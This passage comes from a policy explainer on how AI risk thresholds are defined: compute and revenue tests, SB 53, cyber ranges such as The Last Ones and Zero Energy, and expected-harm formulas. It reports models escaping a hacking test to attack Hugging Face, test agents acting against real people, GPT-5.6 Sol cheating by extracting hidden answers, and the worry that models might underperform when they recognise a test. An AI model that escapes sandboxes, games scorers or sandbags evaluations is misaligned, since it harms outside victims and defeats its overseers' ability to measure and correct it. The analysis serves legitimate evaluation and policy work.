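Some proposals rely on the size of the company instead. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. According to Reason Foundation, it would cover anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. A company's spending doesn't depend on how it divides its compute between training, reinforcement learning and run time, so most of the methods above wouldn't help it avoid the law. Last year's accounts are also available before this year's models.

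But money is an even worse guide than compute to what a particular model can do. A threshold based on it may require paperwork for a large company's harmless models but not for a small company's dangerous one. A revenue threshold can also miss a well-funded laboratory that has little to sell yet. And as chips get cheaper, a threshold set in dollars corresponds to more training.

Money therefore works better as a second condition for deciding who can bear the heavier duties than as a way to find dangerous models. Most of the rules below combine it with compute.

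| Rule | Compute | Money | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | None | The Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties | The Legislature, after yearly advice |
| New York's RAISE bill, as first passed | Over 10^26, or distilled from such a model | About $100 million in training cost, or $5 million if distilled | The legislature, which later brought the law closer to California's |
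| Michigan's House Bill 4668 | None | $100 million in a year and $5 million on one model | The legislature |
| Anthropic's proposal | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Not a law |

### The argument over 10^25

Anthropic published its proposal in June 2026. In October it emerged that the company had been showing a draft bill to members of Congress. A spokesperson said the bill represented the June proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would override some state laws, including California's, so its threshold could replace the one in SB 53.

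David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of his post. On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive called for federal legislation in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Sacks argued that the leading models take about 10^27 FLOP to train, so a threshold of 10^25 is about 100 times too low for rules aimed at them. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that large companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones.

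Sacks also raised the case of a startup that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model, which took 10^25 FLOP to train. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* quotes him as saying that the startup "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime".

This objection is weak against Anthropic's published proposal, which exempts any company with less than $500 million in AI revenue unless it spends over $1 billion on AI research, though it would be strong against a threshold of 10^25 alone. Its strength against the draft bill depends on whether the bill kept that exemption. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, calling the draft a translation of the company's proposals into legislative language. His description suggests that the exemption survived, but only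 the bill's text could settle this.

California's SB 53 handles the fine-tuning problem differently. It counts a person as a "frontier developer" only if they have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, so a startup that downloads a finished model and adds a little training doesn't qualify. A federal bill could copy this wording to answer Sacks.

His threshold of 10^27 FLOP would also miss most of the models from Anthropic, one of the companies it was meant to cover, if Sam McCandlish is right that most of the company's 2026 models took less than 10^26. A lower threshold combined with a test of company size would cover more of them and still exempt small developers, but it would also exempt any small company that builds a dangerous model.

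Sacks considers the proposal an attempt at regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to hurt its competitors. He had made the same charge in October 2025, after Anthropic supported SB 53. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds that protect startups could help "the entire ecosystem". Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rules, but so do investors in startups. Whatever the motives, a rule that exempts small companies seems unlikely to drive them out of business.

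Some safety advocates attacked the draft for the opposite reason, because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face. California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This threshold is separate from the 10^26 operations that make a model subject to the law. However much compute the models took, OpenAI had to report the attack only if it was a "critical safety incident".

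SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a very high level of casualties or damage. The third is loss of control over a model, again only if it causes death or injury. The attack was arguably a loss of control, but no injuries were reported.

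The fourth kind of incident doesn't require an injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens during a test designed to bring it out. That exclusion applies only to this fourth kind, so a loss of control that killed someone during a test would still be reportable. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains the gap partly by saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which describes the exclusion too broadly.

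Whether the exclusion covers the attack is also debatable. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, but had not asked them to leave the test network. Even if the exclusion doesn't apply, the incident would be reportable only if the models deceived OpenAI and materially increased catastrophic risk, and exploiting a security flaw isn't necessarily deception.

To close this gap, the Legislature would have to change the definition of an incident, for example to include any case in which a model breaks into an outside system without permission. Changing the compute threshold would not have closed it. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. By September he was saying that the governor should not have vetoed his earlier, broader bill in 2024.

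The EU also requires developers to report serious incidents, and its rules might have covered the attack. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that this duty has important limits too, and that regulators will need to interpret it in light of its purpose to keep such attacks from going unreported. Ordinary data-breach law sets a lower threshold for disclosure. California already requires companies to disclose when hackers steal certain personal data, whether or not anyone is injured.

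## How is a threshold built on completing a whole dangerous task?

A threshold on end-to-end task success, unlike a compute threshold, depends on what the model does in a test. In a cyber range, for example, the model has to complete every step of an attack in one run.

### Why passing the parts isn't enough

Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a model that has got as far as any one of them has a 90% chance of completing it. Its chance of completing the whole attack is only

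0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

For a chain of n steps, the general formula is

P = p1 × p2 × … × pn

where each p is the chance of completing that step after all the earlier ones have succeeded. Anterola and colleagues use this formula for attacks in which every step is necessary. Long chains need very reliable steps:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing 10 steps | Chance of completing 32 steps |
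|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 3% |
| 95% | 60% | 19% |
| 99% | 90% | 72% |

A model whose success rate on each step rose from 95% to 99% would score only slightly higher on single-step tests, but it would go from usually failing a 32-step attack to usually completing it.

Attackers often have a choice of routes, so the formula underestimates their chance of completing some steps. If they can enter a network either by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, and each method independently works half the time, their chance of getting in is 75%.

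Models can also be bad at joining steps together. *CyScenarioBench*, which describes a set of tests by the AI security company Irregular, reports that models commonly do well at single tasks such as writing code but fail at putting tasks in order or recovering from their own mistakes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows how much better a model can do on single challenges than on a whole attack. This OpenAI model averaged 100% on single challenges in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 52% on challenges in evading detection, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened (well-protected) targets.

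By the same arithmetic, defenders can make an attack much less likely to succeed by making just one necessary step much harder. If a safeguard cuts the chance of success at one of the ten steps from 90% to 10%, the chance of completing the attack falls from 35% to about 4%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes this argument for the company's safeguards, saying that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that OpenAI has placed barriers throughout it.

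### How companies word their cyber thresholds

OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical, and a model can reach either by being able to complete a whole task. It can reach High by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". It can reach Critical if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

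But each level also has an alternative condition that covers only part of an attack. For High, this is automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. For Critical, it is finding unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and writing working exploits for them without human help. A model could therefore reach either level without completing a whole attack.

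A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold when it gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no cyber threshold. In an earlier version, Anthropic described worrying abilities, such as discovering new chains of exploits, but said the exact threshold was not yet clear.

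None of these sentences includes a test procedure. "Reasonably hardened" might mean a network with current software, or one whose staff are watching for intruders. To apply the wording, testers have to choose a specific network and decide how many attempts the model gets.

### The Last Ones

The best-documented test of a complete cyberattack is The Last Ones, a cyber range built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It simulates a company network of about 20 machines divided into four parts. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

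The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't measure whether it could have got in. It then works alone, normally with a budget of 100 million tokens for the text it reads and writes in one attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI-led paper, says the testers tell the model if it has completed the whole task but give it no credit or hints for partial progress.

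The range is easier to attack than a well-run company. It has no defenders or defensive software, the model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms, and the designers made sure a path to the end exists. AISI therefore concludes only that a model that succeeds can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access. That conclusion does not extend to the "reasonably hardened" targets in OpenAI's wording.

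These are the main results AISI has reported, some of them with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI):

| Model | Released | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions with 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
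| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | April 2026 | High, but below 32 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Progress has been fast. GPT-4o, released in 2024, averaged 1.7 steps, though with a tenth of the token budget. By August 2026, four closed models had completed the range, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and the two most reliable did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The assessment also reports that the most cyber-capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. By late November, AISI had announced no newer result for the range on its blog.

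Two models can complete a similar number of steps on average but differ in whether they ever finish the whole task. Kimi K3 got only one step further than Opus 4.6 on average, but it completed the range once, while Opus 4.6 never did. Step counts are still useful because even a failed run adds information. They can show that a model is getting close before it has completed the range.

### Why the published figures differ

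The two figures for Mythos Preview come from different versions of the model. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reports that an earlier checkpoint, a version saved during development, completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and that a newer checkpoint, which it received later, succeeded in 6 of 10. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Anthropic's partners also received the newer checkpoint. Anterola and colleagues list the newer version's 6 of 10 next to an average of 22 steps, but AISI reported that average for the earlier version.

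The newer version isn't clearly better on these runs alone. If the two versions' nine successes had been spread at random across their twenty attempts, one version or the other would have had at least six of them about 37% of the time. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, gives stronger evidence of improvement, because the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier version could not complete it.

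AISI has published two different figures for GPT-5.5. Its first announcement gave 2 of 10, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported, and Anterola and colleagues use the same figure, citing OpenAI's report on the model. A few weeks later AISI gave 3 of 10 without explaining the change. The testers may have repeated the runs or scored one of them differently.

### A rule that turns on one success

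Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold based on this range. A model would trigger stronger safeguards when testers can distinguish its rate of full completion from zero. Testers would have to fix the number of attempts in advance and give every model the same supporting software and a budget of 100 million tokens.

The proposed threshold is the lowest in a series. Higher ones would cover models that find unknown vulnerabilities by themselves and, at the top, models that can break into hardened targets from start to finish. Anterola and colleagues intend the lowest one to trigger closer scrutiny, not to decide whether a model is released.

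If OpenAI and Anthropic had shared the proposed rule in April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have triggered stronger safeguards. In practice, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and introduced safeguards to match. Mythos Preview did at least as well on the range, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

Anterola and colleagues base the rule on a confidence interval, a range of true success rates that fit the observed results, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky run. They use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is designed for counts of successes and failures. The threshold is met when the lower end of this interval is above zero.

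For a 95% interval, the lower end is the success rate at which testers would have only a 2.5% chance of seeing as many successes as they did. With one success in ten runs, that means

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.025

which gives p ≈ 0.0025, or a quarter of one per cent. This is tiny, but it is above zero, so the rule fires.

One success is always enough to meet the threshold, however many runs there are, because the lower end of the confidence interval is exactly zero only when there are no successes. Even one success in a thousand runs gives a lower end of about 0.000025. The confidence interval therefore adds nothing to the rule, which amounts to "at least one success". The rule still depends on a single run, which Anterola and colleagues wanted to avoid.

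This may not be a serious problem, because a model is very unlikely to get through 32 steps by luck, so one genuine success is good evidence that it can sometimes carry out the attack. Models sometimes cheat, so checking that a success is genuine is a separate problem. A simple rule is also harder to dispute. Anterola and colleagues prefer zero to a minimum rate such as 5% partly because someone would have to defend the choice of 5%.

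Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the task in one of ten runs. Under the rule, that would trigger stronger safeguards, although UK AISI and CAISI judged the model "significantly below" the leading ones. In a separate test with 41 browser vulnerabilities, it never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. But the rule is meant to identify models that can complete the whole task at all, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded from the one success that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks. The finding mattered more because Moonshot planned to release the weights, after which nobody could withdraw the model.

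### What ten runs can miss

The more serious weakness of the rule is that it misses models that succeed only occasionally. If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails every one of n runs is (1 − p)^n. At a true rate of 5%, ten runs will all fail about 60% of the time:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, testers need

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

runs, rounded up. For a model with a 5% success rate, that comes to 59.

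| True success rate | Chance of no success in 10 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |

If Kimi K3's true rate is 10%, a second set of ten runs would have about a one-in-three chance of clearing it.

A result of 0 of 10 is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from zero to 31%. Anterola and colleagues list Opus 4.6's success rate as below 5%, but ten failures can't establish that. They give the same figure for Opus 4.5 based on 15 failures. According to AISI, only five of the Opus 4.5 attempts went up to the full 100 million tokens, and five failures are compatible with a true rate as high as 52%. These small samples also weaken Anterola and colleagues' claim that the first completions in 2026 marked a clear change from earlier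 models. The change was probably real, given how much further the newer models got on average, but some earlier models might have completed the range if AISI had tested them more often.

Under this rule, the number of runs determines how capable a model has to be before it is likely to trigger safeguards. With five runs, a model that succeeds 10% of the time won't trigger them more often than not. With 299, even a model that succeeds 1% of the time probably will. Companies that chose their own number would have a reason to choose a small one, so the rule has to set the number for everyone.

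Cost is not a good reason to stop at ten runs. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a run of 100 million tokens at about $85 for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. At $85 each, 59 runs would cost about $5,000 and 299 runs about $25,000. These totals leave out staff and servers, and some models' tokens cost more, but they are still very small compared with the cost of training an advanced model.

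### Requiring a minimum success rate

A rule could instead trigger only when testers are confident that the success rate is above some minimum, such as 5%. A model would then need at least three successes in ten runs, because the lower end of the confidence interval is 2.5% for two successes and 6.7% for three.

| Minimum rate that the lower end must exceed | Successes needed in 10 runs |
|---|---|
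| 0% | 1 |
| 5% | 3 |
| 10% | 4 |
| 20% | 6 |

With a 5% minimum, both versions of Mythos Preview would cross the threshold and Kimi K3 would not. GPT-5.5 would cross it on AISI's later figure but not on the earlier one, so its result would depend on an unexplained difference of one run. Requiring only one success avoids this problem for GPT-5.5, but Kimi K3's result would then depend on a single run.

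The minimum rate also makes the test much worse at detecting dangerous models. A model that completes the attack one time in five would get three or more successes in ten runs only about 32% of the time. With 50 runs, the rule would require seven successes and would detect the same model about 90% of the time. It would still usually miss a model with a true rate of 10%, twice the minimum, because the rule requires strong evidence that the rate is above 5%.

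A regulator could avoid this by reversing the burden of proof. One genuine success would trigger safeguards, and a model would count as below the threshold only after enough failures to make a dangerous success rate unlikely. If the limit were a 5% success rate, the model would have to fail 59 times in a row, because a model at or above that limit would have at most a 5% chance of doing so. Someone would still have to defend the 5% limit, but the number of runs in any test already implies such a choice.

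This approach will produce false alarms, because some models above the threshold will rarely succeed and could do little against a defended network. It therefore suits a threshold that triggers testing and safeguards, but justifying a halt would require evidence about defended targets. AISI says it is developing ranges with active defences.

### How the token budget changes the result

A model that fails with 10 million tokens may succeed with 100 million, because it can explore more and correct more of its mistakes. Anterola and colleagues cite AISI research in which this increase improved results on the range by up to 59%. They therefore treat a fixed token budget as part of the threshold. Otherwise, a company could keep a model below the threshold by giving it fewer tokens.

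They also say the research found no plateau, but McFadyen and colleagues report more mixed results. Of five models they examined on The Last Ones, three were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, probably because it lacked the ability to go further. The newest, the later version of Mythos Preview, had also levelled off, but close to the end of the attack. The models in between are the hardest to judge, because a failure may mean only that they ran out of tokens.

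A fixed token budget makes models comparable, but a low one can understate what they can do. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens in a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, because without this cap the newest models succeed too often for AISI to measure the difference between them. The cap is reasonable for tracking progress over time, but testers deciding whether a model is dangerous should allow at least as many tokens as a serious attacker would use.

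An attacker could easily spend more than $85. Ten attempts at that price would cost $850 and give a model that succeeds 5% of the time a 40% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent and failures don't alert the target. The attacker could also let a single attempt run for a billion tokens, which the range's standard test doesn't cover.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at a range of token budgets instead of a single one. Results at low budgets show what people with little money could do, and those at high budgets show what well-funded groups could do. A threshold could keep the 100-million-token budget for comparing models and add a smaller number of much longer runs for any model that was still improving when it reached that limit.

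## What can make a task-completion result wrong?

A test of a whole dangerous task overstates the danger if the model succeeds only because the test is easier than the real task. It understates the danger if the model has the ability but fails for another reason, such as too little time or the wrong tools.

### Networks with nobody watching

After a model first completed The Last Ones, which has no defenders, AISI built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

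Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. These results are too consistent to be luck. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 74%.

AISI's hardened cyber range was easier to attack than a well-run company's network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. The range had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responding to attacks. AISI had turned off some of Windows' security features because they didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

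Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The same test could therefore overstate the danger to a bank and understate the danger to a small firm with old software and no security staff.

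GPT-6 Astra's results depend heavily on what "hardened" means. The model solved Zero Energy in every run it finished, but Irregular observed no successful attacks by the model on fully hardened targets. Both results can be correct because the targets were different.

Giving the model access to the network at the start can be reasonable, since a real attacker might have stolen a password, but it can change the score a great deal. A model that gets into a network 10% of the time and always completes the rest of the attack would score 100% if testers start it inside the network and 10% if they start it outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version of Zero Energy.

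### Deciding what counts as a success

Testers can also overstate the danger by counting a success that the model got by cheating. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same supporting software. Its estimate depended heavily on how it scored these attempts:

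| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If a company had set a threshold at 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below it on METR's usual method and above it on either of the others. The scoring rule is therefore part of the threshold, and whoever sets the threshold should commit to the rule before the test. Otherwise, a company could see the results first and then choose a rule that puts its model below the threshold.

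METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Instead, it used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

Counting cheating as failure seems the best default, but it can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved the task without cheating if no shortcut had been available. Discarding attempts that involved cheating avoids this problem, but it left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which were among the most informative.

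In a hacking test, cheating can be evidence of the dangerous ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July seemed to do so mainly to learn how their test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. A scorer that checked only the assigned task could have recorded a failure for an agent that had helped break into a real company.

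### Failures that don't show inability

Capability elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. Testers who make too little effort will understate the danger, most often by setting a low token budget.

For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, testers raised the budget on a set of private hacking tasks from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only with the larger budget. Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, which means that

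success rate ≈ a + b × log2(tokens)

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds roughly 5.4 percentage points. If a threshold required a 20% success rate, this model would cross it only with a budget of about 14 million tokens or more.

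Low token budgets distort results most for long tasks, which are often the ones that matter for a threshold. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. When the budget was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of hacking task that the most advanced models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. On a set of healthcare questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI therefore recommends checking whether the score is still rising when the test ends, in which case it is only a lower bound.

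Missing tools can have a similar effect. RAND, a research organisation, gave novices and more technical users eight hours to solve a set of hacking challenges with chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and people almost never solved the harder challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands itself (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). With models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

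Both the models and the tools had changed, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. But anyone who concluded from the first study that AI gave novices little help with hacking would have been wrong within a year.

Some tools are dangerous to give a model. AISI used to allow open internet access in its hacking tests because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 of 122 runs in July 2026 in which agents used that access to act against real people and organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused to approve it. In some runs, AISI had also set the task up wrongly, so that the agent believed it had no legitimate way to succeed, and a failure on such a task would not measure the model's ability.

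AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its testing about two months later with tighter controls on internet access (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. Testing offline is much safer, but a model that fails offline might have succeeded with the tools an attacker would use.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. AISI couldn't tell when the agents in its incident believed they were in a test. If the agents thought the people they targeted were fictional, their behaviour may be weaker evidence of what they would do elsewhere, but it is still evidence of what they can do.

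Neither case shows that a model deliberately underperformed, and a model that cheats to get a higher score is hardly hiding its abilities. But a model that can recognise a test could also learn to do badly on it, and the score alone wouldn't reveal this. METR similarly worries that if later models seem better behaved, they may only have become better at avoiding detection. It thinks outsiders can't rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

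### Harmless substitutes in biology

Biology has no equivalent of a cyber range, because the full task would be to make a dangerous pathogen, which testers can't do lawfully or safely just to measure a model. Much of the work is also physical, so a language model usually needs a person to carry it out. Testers therefore rely on written questions or laboratory tasks that use harmless materials.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave about half of them access to leading AI models as well as the internet. The others had only the internet. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they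 tried to make was harmless.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference is far too small to show whether AI helped or hindered.

The trial was also too small to show that AI had no effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% did, so a real benefit would have been easy to miss. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

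Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded and 55.3% of the internet group did, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

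The trial used harmless materials and didn't test the task from start to finish. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did each step as a separate exercise, with some steps simplified. This made the work easier than a real attempt, so the completion rates may overstate what novices could do outside the trial. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. More skilled users might have got more help from the same models.

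The trial is good evidence that high scores on written biology tests can exaggerate how much a model helps a beginner in the laboratory, but it can't show that a model released in late 2026 is safe. Most of the models were from mid-2025, and GPT-5 arrived only partway through. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Hong and colleagues think newer specialised tools have already reduced this weakness, and they caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

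RAND's hacking results show how quickly a finding of no effect can go out of date. Findings in biology may last longer, because an agent can type every command in a cyberattack, but a person still has to handle the cells in a lab. A regulator could use Hong and colleagues' trial as a baseline and repeat it with newer models, but this takes time. Their results were published in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and companies had released newer models by then.

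### Cost, secrecy and independence

Running a hacking test costs little compared with designing one. A typical successful run of Zero Energy cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Even at the higher price, the 59 runs needed to rule out a 5% success rate would cost about $25,000. But AISI spent five months building the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Sperisen and colleagues expect tests with active defenders to cost much more, and the results will depend on the defenders' skill.

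Testers also have to keep some material secret, because a developer could train on published solutions, even by accident, and its model might then pass from memory. But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a task was fair or the scoring was correct. A sensible compromise would be to publish the rules and token budgets and let a second trusted organisation inspect the tasks and repeat some of the runs.

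Outside testers often depend on the company whose model they are testing. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". If test results trigger legal duties, testers need the right to publish unfavourable ones. They also need access to the model without its usual safeguards, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

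### How quickly tests become too easy

A test stops separating models once all the strongest ones pass it. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI at first adapted public hacking challenges, but began building its own ranges because the challenges were too simple and unrealistic. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but two did.

Testers can keep an old test useful for comparing models by restricting the models, as AISI does with the token cap on its shorter hacking tasks. Without such limits, a test that every new model passes can still work as a threshold, because passing shows that the model has the ability. But the test can't show which model is the most dangerous or how close each is to a higher threshold. Zero Energy also gave little warning, since GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and GPT-6 Astra passed every completed run. A count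 of completed steps, like the one for The Last Ones, might have given more warning.

Cost and time can still distinguish models after their success rates reach 100%. A typical run of Zero Energy took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra's run cost less than half as much. Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Evaluators could then set a threshold at the cost where many more people could afford to attempt an attack.

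## How is expected harm from a model calculated?

A cyber range can show that a model is able to complete an attack. The damage also depends on how many people would try the attack, how often it would work against real targets, and how much harm each success would do. An expected-harm calculation multiplies estimates of these quantities. The result is in dollars or deaths, so people can compare it directly with a risk threshold.

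### The formula

For one kind of attack over one year, the formula is

expected harm = N × P × H

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the average harm from a success. As before, P for an attack with several necessary stages is the product of the stage probabilities.

To find the harm that a model adds, analysts do the calculation twice, once with AI and once without, and subtract:

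added harm = (N_AI × P_AI × H_AI) − (N_0 × P_0 × H_0)

They then add up the results for every kind of attack they consider. Anterola and colleagues also multiply by a number, s, for the release condition. They set s to 1 for public access, so a release that gives attackers half as much use of the model has an s of 0.5.

In this invented example, criminals make 1,000 ransomware attempts a year against small firms, and each success costs $200,000. They get into the network in 20% of attempts, spread through it in half of those cases, and lock the firm's files in half of the cases where they spread, so their overall success rate is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%. A new model first saves them time, so they make 1,500 attempts a year. They then learn to break in with its help 32% of the time, which raises their overall success rate to 8%.

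| | Attempts a year | Success rate | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 5% | $10 million |
| AI increases attempts | 1,500 | 5% | $15 million |
| AI also increases success | 1,500 | 8% | $24 million |

The model adds $14 million a year in expected harm. How much of this comes from the extra attempts and how much from the higher success rate depends on which change comes first. If attempts increase first, they add $5 million and the higher success rate adds $9 million. If the success rate rises first, it adds $6 million and the extra attempts add $8 million.

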